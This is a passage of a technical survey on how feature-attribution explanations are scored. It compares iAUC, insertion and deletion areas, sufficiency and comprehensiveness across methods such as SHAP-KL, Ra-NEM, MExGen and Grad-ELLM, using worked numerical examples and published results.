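The researchers argue that a distribution-aware method would highlight "an appropriate ratio of positive and negative features" for a patient with a 52% risk of death. It might, but it could also keep the forecast near 52% by highlighting neither kind, as in the example of the note with two cancelling words.

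In practice the true distribution F is unknown, so these methods use the surrogate's full-input prediction instead. If that prediction is wrong, they optimize for the wrong target. In the earlier example, patients with the same note return 75% of the time, but the surrogate predicts 95%. Because iAUC uses real outcomes, the area is largest for fragments from which the surrogate predicts about 75%, whereas a method that uses only the surrogate's prediction ranks fragments that support 95% highest.

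### SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL

Gradient-based training can't maximize iAUC directly, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the order, and therefore the area, exactly the same. Trying every order isn't possible either, since 128 tokens have about 4 × 10^215 of them. Jethani and colleagues therefore built two methods that keep the KL divergence but replace the search for an order with an easier problem. Both estimate Shapley values for this value function:

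```
v(s) = −KL( p_surr(y | x) || p_surr(y | m(x, s)) )
```

A subset s has a value of zero if it gives the same forecast as the full input, and a negative value otherwise. In the two-feature note, the values are −0.003 for a blank note, −0.003 for "denies", −0.056 for "chest pain" and 0 for both. The resulting Shapley values are 0.028 for "denies" and −0.025 for "chest pain", so SHAP-KL ranks "denies" first, which is the best ranking here.

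To avoid computing the value of every subset, SHAP-KL samples subsets and fits one score per feature by least squares:

```
minimise over φ:  E_s [ ( v(s) − v(blank) − sum of φ over visible features )² ]
```

The scores of the visible features should add up to the improvement over a blank input, exactly for the full input and as closely as possible for partial inputs. The partial inputs are sampled from the same Shapley kernel that SHAP uses. The loss changes smoothly with the scores, so it is easy to minimize.

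SHAP-KL solves the problem separately for each input. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output the scores, using the same squared error averaged over many inputs. For 2,500 retinal photographs, SHAP-KL took about 106 hours, while FastSHAP-KL took 31 seconds after about 49 hours of training.

Neither method optimizes iAUC itself, so a method that explains the predicted class can still beat them, as happened on the discharge notes. The area for a 128-token note depends on 128 subsets, each containing the one before. A token's Shapley value averages over the roughly 10^38 subsets that leave it out, almost none of which are used to compute the area.

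Duplicate features show how the two averages can disagree. Suppose a record has a diagnosis in two fields and the patient's age in a third. The evaluator gives the true outcome a probability of 0.61 from a blank record, 0.74 from age alone and 0.82 from the diagnosis, whether it sees one copy or both. With age and diagnosis together, it is certain. The average log-likelihoods for this patient are:

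| Ranking | One field | Two | Three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, age, second copy | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | **−0.067** |
| Age, diagnosis, second copy | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | **−0.100** |
| Diagnosis, second copy, age | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | **−0.133** |

The diagnosis improves the log-likelihood by 0.3 and age improves it by 0.2. But the two copies of the diagnosis split its credit, so each has a Shapley value of 0.15, and age comes first. SHAP-KL therefore produces the second ranking. No method that gives identical fields identical scores can produce the first ranking unless all three fields tie, because age has to come either before both copies or after both.

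### Can a different weighting help?

*WeightedSHAP* traces some of the Shapley value's bad orders to its equal treatment of subset sizes. A feature's effect when added to two others counts as much as its effect when added to 50, even if one is much more informative. The paper judges a ranking by its prediction recovery error:

```
AUP = Σ_k | f(x) − E[ f(X) | top k features ] |
```

This is the total gap between the model's prediction and the expected prediction given the top k features, so lower is better. Like iAUC, it depends only on the nested subsets of one ranking, but it measures absolute error instead of KL divergence.

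The paper's simplest examples use a linear model with two correlated features. In all four settings tested, ranking by Shapley value puts the wrong feature first for some inputs, and the share of such inputs grows with the correlation. For example, if the model is f = 1.5x1 + x2 and the correlation is 0.6, the prediction for the input x1 = −1, x2 = 2 is 0.5. The expected prediction is −2.1 given only x1, an error of 2.6, and 3.8 given only x2, an error of 3.3. x1 should therefore come first because it gives the smaller error, but the Shapley values are −2.7 for x1 and 3.2 for x2, which puts x2 first by either signed or absolute score.

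With 100 features and the same correlation, Shapley order had an AUP of 1.65. Ranking features by their effect when added last reduced it to 1.49. However, that effect is harder to estimate from samples, with an error of 9.23 compared with 6.16 for the Shapley value. The proposed method tries several weightings of the subset sizes and keeps the one with the lowest AUP, which was 0.77. Equal weighting, which gives the Shapley value, is one of the candidates, so the result can't be worse than Shapley order by this measure.

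The gains are harder to interpret on real data. For a fraud-detection dataset, the top 14 features under the new weighting gave an AUROC of 0.995, which Shapley order never reached, even with all the features included. So 14 features apparently predicted better than the full set, which suggests errors in the models.

Reweighting doesn't help with duplicates. If all the weight goes to the effect a feature has alone, each copy of the diagnosis scores 0.3 and age scores 0.2. Both copies then rank ahead of age, and this is the worst of the three rankings.

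### No ranking is best at every size

Sometimes the best single feature isn't part of the best pair. Jethani and colleagues describe three features, of which x1 and x2 predict the label perfectly together but poorly alone, while x3 predicts it almost perfectly by itself. A ranking that starts with x3, the best single feature, can't have x1 and x2, the best pair, as its top two.

To put numbers on this, suppose x1 and x2 are fair coin flips, the label is 1 if they differ, and x3 matches the label 95% of the time. For an input where x3 is right, the probabilities of the true label are:

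| Features shown | One | Two | Three | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, then x1, then x2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | −0.034 |
| x1, then x2, then x3 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | −0.231 |
| Best set of each size | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | −0.017 |

The last row isn't a ranking, because it includes x3 at the first step but not at the second. The best real ranking starts with x3, even though this makes its pair at the second step slightly worse. If x3 matched the label less than about 71% of the time, starting with x1 and x2 would be better.

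*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a reason to distrust iAUC altogether. It argues that a feature's worth depends on which others are visible, while an inclusion curve tests each feature only alongside those ranked above it. In its example, a photograph of a ship, one pixel of sky and one of water reveal more than any two pixels from the ship, but when 64 pixels can be shown, the ship's outline is more useful.

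The argument is sound, but their ship experiment doesn't test it. Their own method, DoRaR, chose mostly sky and water when it selected four patches of 4 × 4 pixels, but it included details of the ship when it selected 64 separate pixels. Both selections cover 64 pixels, so the difference comes from the shape of the pieces.

Qin and colleagues instead fix the number and size of the pieces in advance and test each selection as a group. They measure the accuracy of predictions from the selected pieces and the accuracy of predictions from everything else, which should be low. If two methods select the same number of pieces of the same size, one counts as better only if it is at least as good on both measures.

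In their results on handwritten digits, the ranking of methods changes with the number of patches selected. With four patches, VIBI, which trains its selector and predictor together, came third of seven methods on the first measure (72.0%, against 81.3% for DoRaR). With 24 patches, it was nominally first, at 89.6% against 89.1%. A test at one size suits someone who knows how much they will show. Averaging over n is meant for everyone else, since a test at one size doesn't show how the methods compare at other sizes.

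In response to this kind of objection, Møller and colleagues argue that any single heatmap makes the same assumption, which they call monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the best set of n features is always contained in the best set of n + 1, so the ranking with the largest area gives the best set at every size. They concede that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but point out that the alternative is a separate heatmap for each size.

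This reply overstates what a researcher claims by publishing a single ranking. The researcher is committed to nested sets, but not to each set being the best of its size. In the three-feature case, monotonicity fails, but there is still a ranking with the largest area. That ranking is a compromise, and it would mislead only readers who assumed its top two features were the best pair.

### Searching for the best order

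Researchers have also tried to optimize this kind of score directly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) searches for the tokens that best preserve a text classifier's confidence when it sees only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the input. The sets for different sizes don't have to be nested, so the three-feature problem doesn't arise, but the result is four explanations instead of one ranking. With equal compute, the paper's Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat a random search.

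A year later, Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, searched over complete rankings. Their target combined two averages over all subset sizes, one for adding words in order of importance and one for removing them. They used a beam search:

1. Try every word in first place and keep the 100 best choices.
2. Extend each of these with every remaining word in second place, and again keep the 100 best.
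3. Repeat until every word has a place, then take the best complete ranking.

Beam search works here because the score depends only on the order of the features and is a sum over subset sizes, so the search can score partial rankings. On film review sentences averaging 19 words, it reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random rankings. A beam width of 10 did almost as well as a width of 100.

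Optimizing a measure directly often leads to exploiting it, so Zhou and Shah also checked whether their rankings did this with the target score. The rankings did well on average on several other measures, and there was no strong evidence that they exploited flaws in the classifier.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (*Learn to Rank*, 2026) trained a network to produce image heatmaps with good insertion and deletion areas. They replaced sorting with a smooth approximation in which a region can be partly in first place and partly in second, so that small changes in the scores affect the area. They ranked regions instead of single pixels because they expected a network that ranks pixels to exploit fine patterns that the classifier is oddly sensitive to.

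Optimizing for insertion area doesn't guarantee the highest score. Schinagl and colleagues compared their network with Metric-Driven Attributions, an earlier method that searches for the best order of patches in each image separately. On one image classifier, both had an insertion area of 0.611, while TIS, which estimates importance by removing groups of patches, had 0.638. Schinagl and colleagues' network reached 0.649 only after three extra training steps on each test image.

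### Ra-NEM

In October 2026, Møller and colleagues published Ra-NEM, which trains a network to rank all 50,176 pixels of an image. The network reads the inner layers of the image classifier under study, which itself doesn't change. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network gives every pixel a score.
2. The program adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and sorts the results.
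3. It draws a random number k, keeps the top k pixels and fills in the rest with zeros, blur or noise.
4. The classifier processes the masked image, and the network adjusts its scores to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full image.

Every k is equally likely, so the average result over many steps is the area under the insertion curve. The second step is the "Gumbel top-k trick", in which taking the k largest noisy scores is the same as drawing k pixels one after another without replacement, with each pixel's chance proportional to the exponential of its score. Pixels with similar scores therefore change places often, and the network can learn which order works better. This method needs only one sort for any k, whereas a related trick used by L2X makes a separate draw for each selected feature, which becomes too slow for thousands of pixels.

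The mask is still all or nothing, so step 4 needs one more approximation. The classifier receives the real mask, but the program treats the mask as a smooth curve around the k-th highest score when it calculates how to adjust the scores.

Møller and colleagues also bound the error from testing only m of the d possible sizes:

```
P( |estimate − area| > t )  ≤  2 exp( −2 m t² / ( (1 − f)(b − a) ) )
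```

Here a and b are the lowest and highest points of the curve, and f is (m − 1)/d. The printed version has (b − a), but the inequality they cite for it has (b − a)². The printed version is valid but looser for probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. The square would be necessary for log-likelihoods, whose range can exceed 1.

The bound is loose for a single image. Ra-NEM uses six sizes per image, and if the curve covers the full range from 0 to 1, the bound guarantees only an error below 0.55 with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would take about 730 sizes. But training uses 10,000 images ten times each, so the errors largely average out. Even so, increasing the number of sizes per image from one to six raised faithfulness on the ResNet50 classifier from 0.520 to 0.607.

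Faithfulness here means the insertion area minus the deletion area, with blur as the filling for insertion and zeros for deletion. Over four classifiers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, ahead of 0.455 for the next method, Information Bottleneck Attribution. That method ran on only three of the four. On those three, Ra-NEM averaged 0.490, so the comparison hardly changes. The results for each classifier vary much more:

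| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the classifier's output, and NEMt is an older relative of Ra-NEM. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth, behind four methods that don't optimize the area. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking in one pass, while most of the other methods query the classifier about each image. The single pass takes 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 12.8 for RISE. Ra-NEM's lead on ResNet50 may also be smaller than its published score of 0.607 suggests, because five further training runs scored between 0.581 and 0.602.

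The filling affects the scores almost as much as the method does. On ConvNeXt, using the same filling for both curves gave:

| Filling | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Møller and colleagues note that the order of the methods stays the same. It does in this table, but in the main results for the same classifier, which combine blur and zeros, Integrated Gradients scores higher than RISE (0.332 to 0.253). Ra-NEM's first place is the only position that stays the same in all the results.

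They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly optimized the insertion or deletion curve before, but Zhou and Shah did it for text in 2022, and Schinagl and colleagues did it for images in April 2026, with a trained network much like Ra-NEM. Hase and colleagues came close in 2021, although they used four sizes and didn't require a single ranking. Ra-NEM's contribution is to combine random k with the Gumbel top-k trick, which makes it practical to rank every pixel.

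### What about iAUC itself?

None of these methods maximizes the 2023 iAUC, which uses the log-likelihood of the true label according to a surrogate. Ra-NEM, for example, raises the probability of the predicted class according to the original classifier, which never trained on masked images. In the two-feature note, the predicted class is "readmitted", so a method like Ra-NEM would rank "chest pain" first, because that raises the probability of "readmitted" to 70%. But the ranking with the largest iAUC starts with "denies".

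Adapting the beam search to iAUC looks straightforward, since iAUC also depends only on order and adds up over subset sizes. The search would use the surrogate to choose the features that keep the KL divergence lowest. With a beam of one, a 128-token note would take about 8,250 surrogate runs. This is close to the largest number of subsets per input that Jethani and colleagues tried for SHAP-KL (8,192), so a basic version is feasible to compute. A beam of one can miss pairs such as x1 and x2, which are useless until both are visible, and a beam of ten would take about ten times as many runs.

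The search would also find the surrogate's mistakes, such as a word that changes its output too much. Scoring the result with a separately trained surrogate would reduce the problem, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, as the imitation attack on EVAL-X showed.

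## How does iAUC differ from deletion, sufficiency and other curve scores?

Papers on feature attribution report many area-under-the-curve scores that resemble iAUC but measure something else. The tests behind them differ in whether they add or remove features, what they measure at each step, which model makes the predictions, and which label they use.

| Score | Features | Quantity | Evaluating model | Label | Better |
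|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion AUC | Added, top-ranked first | Class probability | Original | Explained class, usually the predicted one | Higher |
| Deletion AUC | Removed, top-ranked first | Class probability | Original | Same as insertion | Lower |
| Inclusion AUC | Added, top-ranked first | Accuracy | Trained on partial inputs | Original model's top class | Higher |
| Exclusion AUC | Removed, top-ranked first | Accuracy | Trained on partial inputs | Original model's top class | Lower |
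| Comprehensiveness | Removed, top-ranked first | Average drop in output | Original | Predicted class | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Removed, bottom-ranked first | Average drop in output | Original | Predicted class | Lower |
| iAUC (2023) | Added, top-ranked first | Log-likelihood | Surrogate | True label | Higher |

The names of these scores are easy to confuse. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) uses "Inclusion AUC" for the accuracy-based score and "iAUC" for a version based on the model's output, which it pairs with "dAUC". That iAUC is an insertion area, not the log-likelihood score of 2023. The sign of a published value usually shows which of the two it is, because an area under log-likelihoods can't be positive and an area under probabilities can't be negative.

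Papers also differ on whether a higher score is better. Hsia and colleagues subtract in the opposite order when they compute sufficiency, so a higher sufficiency score is better in their work. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) plots how often the predicted class flips, so a larger area is better for deletion and worse for insertion.

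### Three quantities, three winners

Suppose three attribution methods each pick one feature for ten patients, and an evaluator predicts the outcome from that feature. In this made-up example, the choice of quantity decides which method wins:

| Method | Probability of the true label | Accuracy | Mean probability | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.51 for all ten | **100%** | 0.51 | −0.673 |
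| Y | 0.95 for nine, 0.05 for one | 90% | 0.86 | **−0.346** |
| Z | 0.99 for nine, 0.0001 for one | 90% | **0.89** | −0.930 |

X has the highest accuracy although its features barely change the predictions. Z has the highest mean probability because a confident mistake can lower a single patient's probability by at most 1. Log-likelihood has no such limit, so Z's one mistake puts it last on that score.

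### Predicted or true label?

Scoring against the predicted class can reward the overconfidence that Lemma 3 describes. In that example, the predicted class is always class 1, and the explanation often hides the feature that counts against it. The mean log-likelihoods are:

| Scored against | Full input | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True label | −0.624 | −0.848 |
| Predicted class | −0.416 | −0.310 |

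The explanation looks worse than the full input by the first measure and better by the second. Insertion AUC normally uses the predicted class, so an insertion curve can rise above its final value even with a perfect evaluator and no access to true labels.

### How adding and removing are related

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two uses of one formula, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Edin and colleagues write it as an average drop in the model's output f over N removal steps:

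```
AOPC(f, x, r) = (1/N) Σ_i [ f(x) − f( x without r_1, …, r_i ) ]
```

Here r is the order of removal. Starting with the top-ranked feature gives comprehensiveness, and starting with the bottom-ranked one gives sufficiency.

Sufficiency is an inclusion test run backwards. Removing the bottom i features leaves the top N − i, so sufficiency equals the full output minus the average output from the top 0, 1, …, N − 1 features. In the additive model from earlier, whose features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, those outputs are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. They average 0.5, so the sufficiency is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For a fixed model, dataset and filling, sufficiency and insertion area therefore rank attribution methods in the same order.

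Deletion is different because removing the top i features leaves the bottom N − i. A ranking's deletion area is the insertion area of the reversed ranking, apart from how the two ends of the curve count. It measures how well the model still performs with the features that the attribution method ranks as least important.

### Duplicate features

Inclusion and exclusion tests can disagree when two features carry the same information. In the hospital record that stores a diagnosis twice and the patient's age once, the mean log-likelihood was −0.5 for a blank record, −0.3 for age alone, −0.2 for the diagnosis and 0 for both. The three possible rankings score as follows:

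| Ranking | Inclusion average (higher is better) | After removing one, two, three fields | Exclusion average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, age, second copy | **−0.067** | 0, −0.2, −0.5 | −0.233 |
| Age, diagnosis, second copy | −0.100 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.5 | **−0.300** |
| Diagnosis, second copy, age | −0.133 | 0, −0.3, −0.5 | −0.267 |

When the inputs include age and two copies of the diagnosis, the best ranking for inclusion is the worst for exclusion. One copy of the diagnosis is enough to make a prediction, so adding the second does not help in an inclusion test. In an exclusion test, removing one copy does no damage while the other remains, whereas removing age makes the prediction worse immediately.

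SHAP-KL puts age first, which is the best ranking for exclusion but not for inclusion. Neither result is wrong, because the two scores suit different uses. Highlighting a few fields for a clinician requires a ranking that does well on inclusion. But if the goal is to stop a model from using the diagnosis, both copies have to be deleted, and an inclusion curve would not show this.

Some papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get one number. In the table, subtracting the exclusion average from the inclusion average gives 0.167, 0.200 and 0.133. The ranking that starts with age therefore scores highest, but the combined score hides the disagreement between the tests.

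Hill and colleagues report a mild case of such disagreement. Their method, OrdShap, shuffles the order of a sequence to separate a feature's value from its position, and they tested it on 200 samples from each of five prediction tasks. On four tasks, OrdShap had the best Inclusion AUC and Exclusion AUC. On film reviews, it beat SHAP on inclusion (0.866 to 0.863) but lost to it on exclusion (0.779 to 0.766, where lower is better). For predicting the length of a hospital stay on one dataset, SHAP ranked second of seven methods on inclusion and fourth on exclusion. The tests also shuffled the visible features, which favors OrdShap, so its lead is weak evidence of how it would do on ordinary curves. Duplicates may not be the cause of the disagreement, since differences this small could also come from chance.

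### Does the insertion area equal one minus the deletion area?

Møller and colleagues state that it does, provided both curves use the same filling for hidden features. If this held for the usual deletion test, running both tests would be a waste of time. It holds only for their own version of deletion:

```
deletion(i) = 1 − output from the top d − i features
```

Keeping the top d − i features means removing the i least important ones, but the sentence introducing the formula says the opposite, that features are removed "in the order of decreasing relevance". Under the formula, the deletion curve is the insertion curve read from right to left and flipped, so the two areas add up to almost exactly 1. The small error arises because the two averages count different end points. It equals the full output minus the blank output, divided by d, which is negligible for an image with 50,176 pixels.

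This version of deletion is the same as sufficiency, at least when the output for the full input is 1. This relation does not hold for the usual deletion test. If we use the evaluator's probabilities instead of the log-likelihoods for the hospital record, the ranking that starts with age has an insertion area of 0.91 and a usual deletion area of 0.75, which add up to 1.66.

The difference matters for Ra-NEM, which trains for insertion. Møller and colleagues argue from the identity that the same reasoning covers deletion and combinations of the two, but the duplicate example shows that the best ranking for one test can be the worst for the other. If their published faithfulness scores were computed with the formula, the deletion part is a second insertion test that uses zeros instead of blur. If they were computed as the sentence describes, they combine two different tests, and the theory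 covers only one.

### Comparing scores between models

The earlier additive models showed that a perfect ranking can score 0.75 on one model and 0.90 on another. Edin and colleagues also give a more extreme pair, in which features interact:

```
OR model:   0.7 (x1 or x2)  + 0.3 (x3 or x4)
AND model:  0.7 (x1 and x2) + 0.3 (x3 and x4)
```

Both models output 1 when all four features are present. In the OR model, each pair works like a duplicated field, so removing one feature changes the output little. In the AND model, removing either member of a pair removes the pair's whole contribution. Comprehensiveness can range from 0.325 to 0.600 on the OR model and from 0.650 to 0.925 on the AND model, so the worst ranking of the AND model's features scores higher than the best ranking of the OR model's.

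Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading conferences and journals that compare AOPC between models. Several used these comparisons to argue that a new training method or architecture makes a model easier to explain. But a model could score higher just because it relies on fewer features or combines them differently.

Their normalized AOPC avoids this because it is 0 for the worst possible ranking of an input's features and 1 for the best. On this scale, an AOPC of 0.600 on the OR model becomes 1, and 0.650 on the AND model becomes 0.

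To see how much this matters in practice, they applied eight attribution methods to twelve language models trained on film and business reviews, news topics and sentence pairs. They then compared rankings before and after normalization using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated:

| Data | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
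|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalization changed the order of the models more than the order of the methods in nine of the ten comparisons, all except sufficiency on SNLI. Edin and colleagues conclude that raw scores are fine for comparing methods on one model. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but the methods' correlations are not all close to 1. The order can change because each input has its own limits on the score. A shortfall of 0.05 is half the range on an input where scores can vary by only 0.1, but a tenth of the range where they can vary by 0.5.

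Some gaps between models remain after normalization. On long Yelp reviews, the best attribution method (DecompX) reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model trained on film reviews, but only 0.44 on a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as features acting independently, fit RoBERTa's inner workings less well.

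The main drawback is the computation needed to find the limits. A beam search that kept five orders at each step was enough for most datasets. It took about one minute for a text with 100 features and ten minutes for one with 512 tokens. On AG-News, the search had to keep 1,000 orders even though the texts are short, possibly because some words there matter only in combination and a narrow search discards them too early.

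The same rescaling could make iAUC more comparable between datasets and evaluators, but the search for the upper limit would have to ignore the true label. Otherwise it would find rankings that leak the label, such as one that hides "denies" only for patients who return to hospital, and no method without access to the label could reach 1. Searching for the smallest KL divergence from the full-input prediction would avoid this.

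### What replaces the label in generated text?

A model that writes a summary has no single label to predict. It produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The usual substitute for the label is the model's original response, whose log-probability is a sum over tokens:

```
log p( response | prompt ) = Σ_t log p( token t | prompt, tokens before t )
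```

To test an attribution, the evaluator hides part of the prompt, feeds the model its original response token by token instead of generating a new one, and records the probability of each token. Suppose the model summarized a discharge note as "chest pain", with a probability of 0.60 for "chest" and 0.98 for "pain" after "chest". When the evaluator hides a sentence of the note, the probabilities fall to 0.10 and 0.95. The average log-probability falls from −0.27 to −1.18, almost entirely because of "chest". "Pain" stays likely because the model can still see "chest" in the response. In a long response, many tokens are similarly predictable from the ones before them, so averaging over all tokens can make an important sentence look minor.

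Using the model's own response as the label also brings back the problems of class-dependent methods. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer "no" even if the prompt gives "yes" a probability of 55%. An attribution method that explains "no" can then hide the evidence for "yes", which makes "no" more likely than it was under the full prompt. This is label leakage, with the random answer treated as the true label. A model that always picks the most likely token avoids it, because the response then depends only on the prompt, but the score can still reward overconfidence in the predicted answer.

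### What counts as a feature?

The tokens a language model has already written are also inputs to its next prediction, so an attribution method can give them credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The earlier French words help predict that an adjective comes next, but the English word "black" determines which one.

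Nguyen measured the effect with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, an open language model. The model answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. The tokens it had already written received 29% of the attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, mainly a start marker that carries no content. A reader who saw only these percentages might conclude that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the "self-attribution fallacy".

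When Nguyen kept the written tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one, and on average the two shared only 56% of their top five tokens.

Changing the score had a similar effect. Nguyen explained the same token using its logit (the model's raw score before conversion to a probability), its probability and its log-probability. The correlations between the resulting rankings were between 0.47 and 0.62. The rankings for probability and log-probability can differ, even though the two always rise and fall together, because Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a blank input, and taking the logarithm gives more weight to the parts of the path where the probability is low.

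Nguyen therefore recommends stating five things with every attribution: the score, what stays fixed, the output under study, how the model generates it, and which features can receive credit. A deletion or insertion test should then hide only those features and use the same score. It should score the original response, because generating a new one tests something else. These rules make the tests consistent but don't specify which combination to use.

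### Sentences, phrases and words

Long prompts make token-by-token tests expensive and hard to read. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present a method called MExGen that works from coarse to fine:

1. Split the source text into sentences and score each one by dropping sentences and measuring the change in the response.
2. Split the highest-scored sentences into phrases or words and score those, leaving the other sentences whole.
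3. Rank all the resulting pieces by score.

When the model's probabilities are available, the change is the drop in the average log-probability of the original response. For the many commercial models that return only text, there is little alternative to generating a new response from the shortened source and measuring how similar it is to the original, as MExGen does. Nguyen warns about this procedure. A new summary can use different words without losing any content, or the model may replace a missing fact with a guess that happens to be similar.

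The two kinds of score give rather different rankings. For summaries of news articles, the log-probability ranking correlated at 0.43 to 0.58 with the rankings from five text-based scores. Those five rankings mostly correlated more strongly with one another.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated the rankings by removing the top pieces, up to 20% of the source's tokens, and plotting the drop in score. The area under this curve is a comprehensiveness score limited to that first 20%. They compared three versions of MExGen with PartitionSHAP, an existing tool for long texts, in eight combinations of models and datasets for summarizing and answering questions. All three versions scored higher than PartitionSHAP in seven of them. The gap was largest for Llama 3 on questions about short passages, where the three versions scored between 54.9 and 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. PartitionSHAP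 won the eighth comparison by 33.2 to 32.1.

They also asked two language models to rank the pieces of the source by importance to their own summaries. The results for the LIME-based version of MExGen were:

| Articles | Model | Score | MExGen | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite 3.3 | Log-probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite 3.3 | Text similarity | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | Text similarity | 12.7 | 10.5 |
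| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite 3.3 | Log-probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite 3.3 | Text similarity | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | Text similarity | 14.1 | 13.5 |

MExGen won every comparison, but it had the advantage of computing its rankings from the same score that the test used. The two models had no definition of "important" to work from. DeepSeek-V3, the much larger one, came close on one dataset. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may do better.

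In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on text similarity were more faithful to the model, and 35% thought those based on log-probability were. Most (64%) also preferred the text-similarity explanations, while 31% preferred the log-probability ones. In automatic tests, however, log-probability rankings were the most robust across different evaluation scores. The participants could judge only whether a highlighted passage looked like a plausible source for the summary. Curve scores are meant to replace this kind of human benchmark.

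### Keeping the same number of words

Ranking tests don't use the sizes of the attribution scores. In 2024, Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed two tests that do, by scaling each score to lie between 0 and 1 and treating it as a probability. One test keeps each token with its probability, like a sufficiency test, and the other removes each token with that probability, like a comprehensiveness test. Both measure how much the model's next-token predictions change.

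Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in this design. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so it does well on the keeping test even if it chooses words poorly. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while most real methods kept about 20. Random scores came second of eight on the keeping test, with 0.132. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines a model's attention weights with gradients, came first with 0.138 and kept 62 words.

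To fix this, they raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. Suppose three tokens have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. For a target of 0.3, α is about 2.75, and the chances of keeping the tokens become 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Repeating this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it is the final score. Like iAUC, this score averages over explanation sizes. But two methods that rank the tokens in the same order can get different scores, because the relative sizes of their token scores affect which tokens are likely to stay.

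Huang and Chan tested nine methods, including random scores, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, using three classification datasets and two sets of open-ended prompts. For open-ended text, they measured the change at every fifth token of the response. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on the removal test for both models, but narrowly. On one model, its lead of 0.919 to 0.887 came mainly from one dataset of yes/no questions, where scores were above 2, compared with below 1 on the other datasets. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth. On the other model, it led by 0.520 to 0.517.

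They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the classification data, removing or adding 5% of the tokens at a time. The best method differed between the two tests on both models. On Llama, Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's representation at a time, did best on deletion, and DeepLIFT, a gradient-like method, did best on insertion. On Mistral, raw attention weights did best on deletion and plain gradients did best on insertion.

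On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, random scores came last when tokens were kept, but beat three of the seven real methods on average when tokens were removed. Nguyen found the opposite pattern with rankings for single tokens, where Integrated Gradients beat random orders for 91% of tokens on deletion and 78% on insertion. The two studies used different models, methods and ways of hiding tokens, so they don't settle whether removing or keeping tokens better distinguishes a good attribution from a random one.

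## Which attribution methods score best?

No attribution method has come first on every kind of data. The main evidence comes from two comparisons by Jethani and colleagues, one of eight methods on photographs and one of ten methods on clinical data. In both comparisons, a method that scores best on one test can be mediocre on another.

### Photographs

For the FastSHAP paper, Jethani and colleagues explained 1,000 images from each of two collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. They measured how often the evaluator's top class matched the original model's:

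| Method | CIFAR-10 inclusion | CIFAR-10 exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Imagenette exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.78 | **0.42** | 0.79 | **0.51** |
| SHAP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| SHAP-S | **0.86** | 0.54 | **0.82** | 0.61 |
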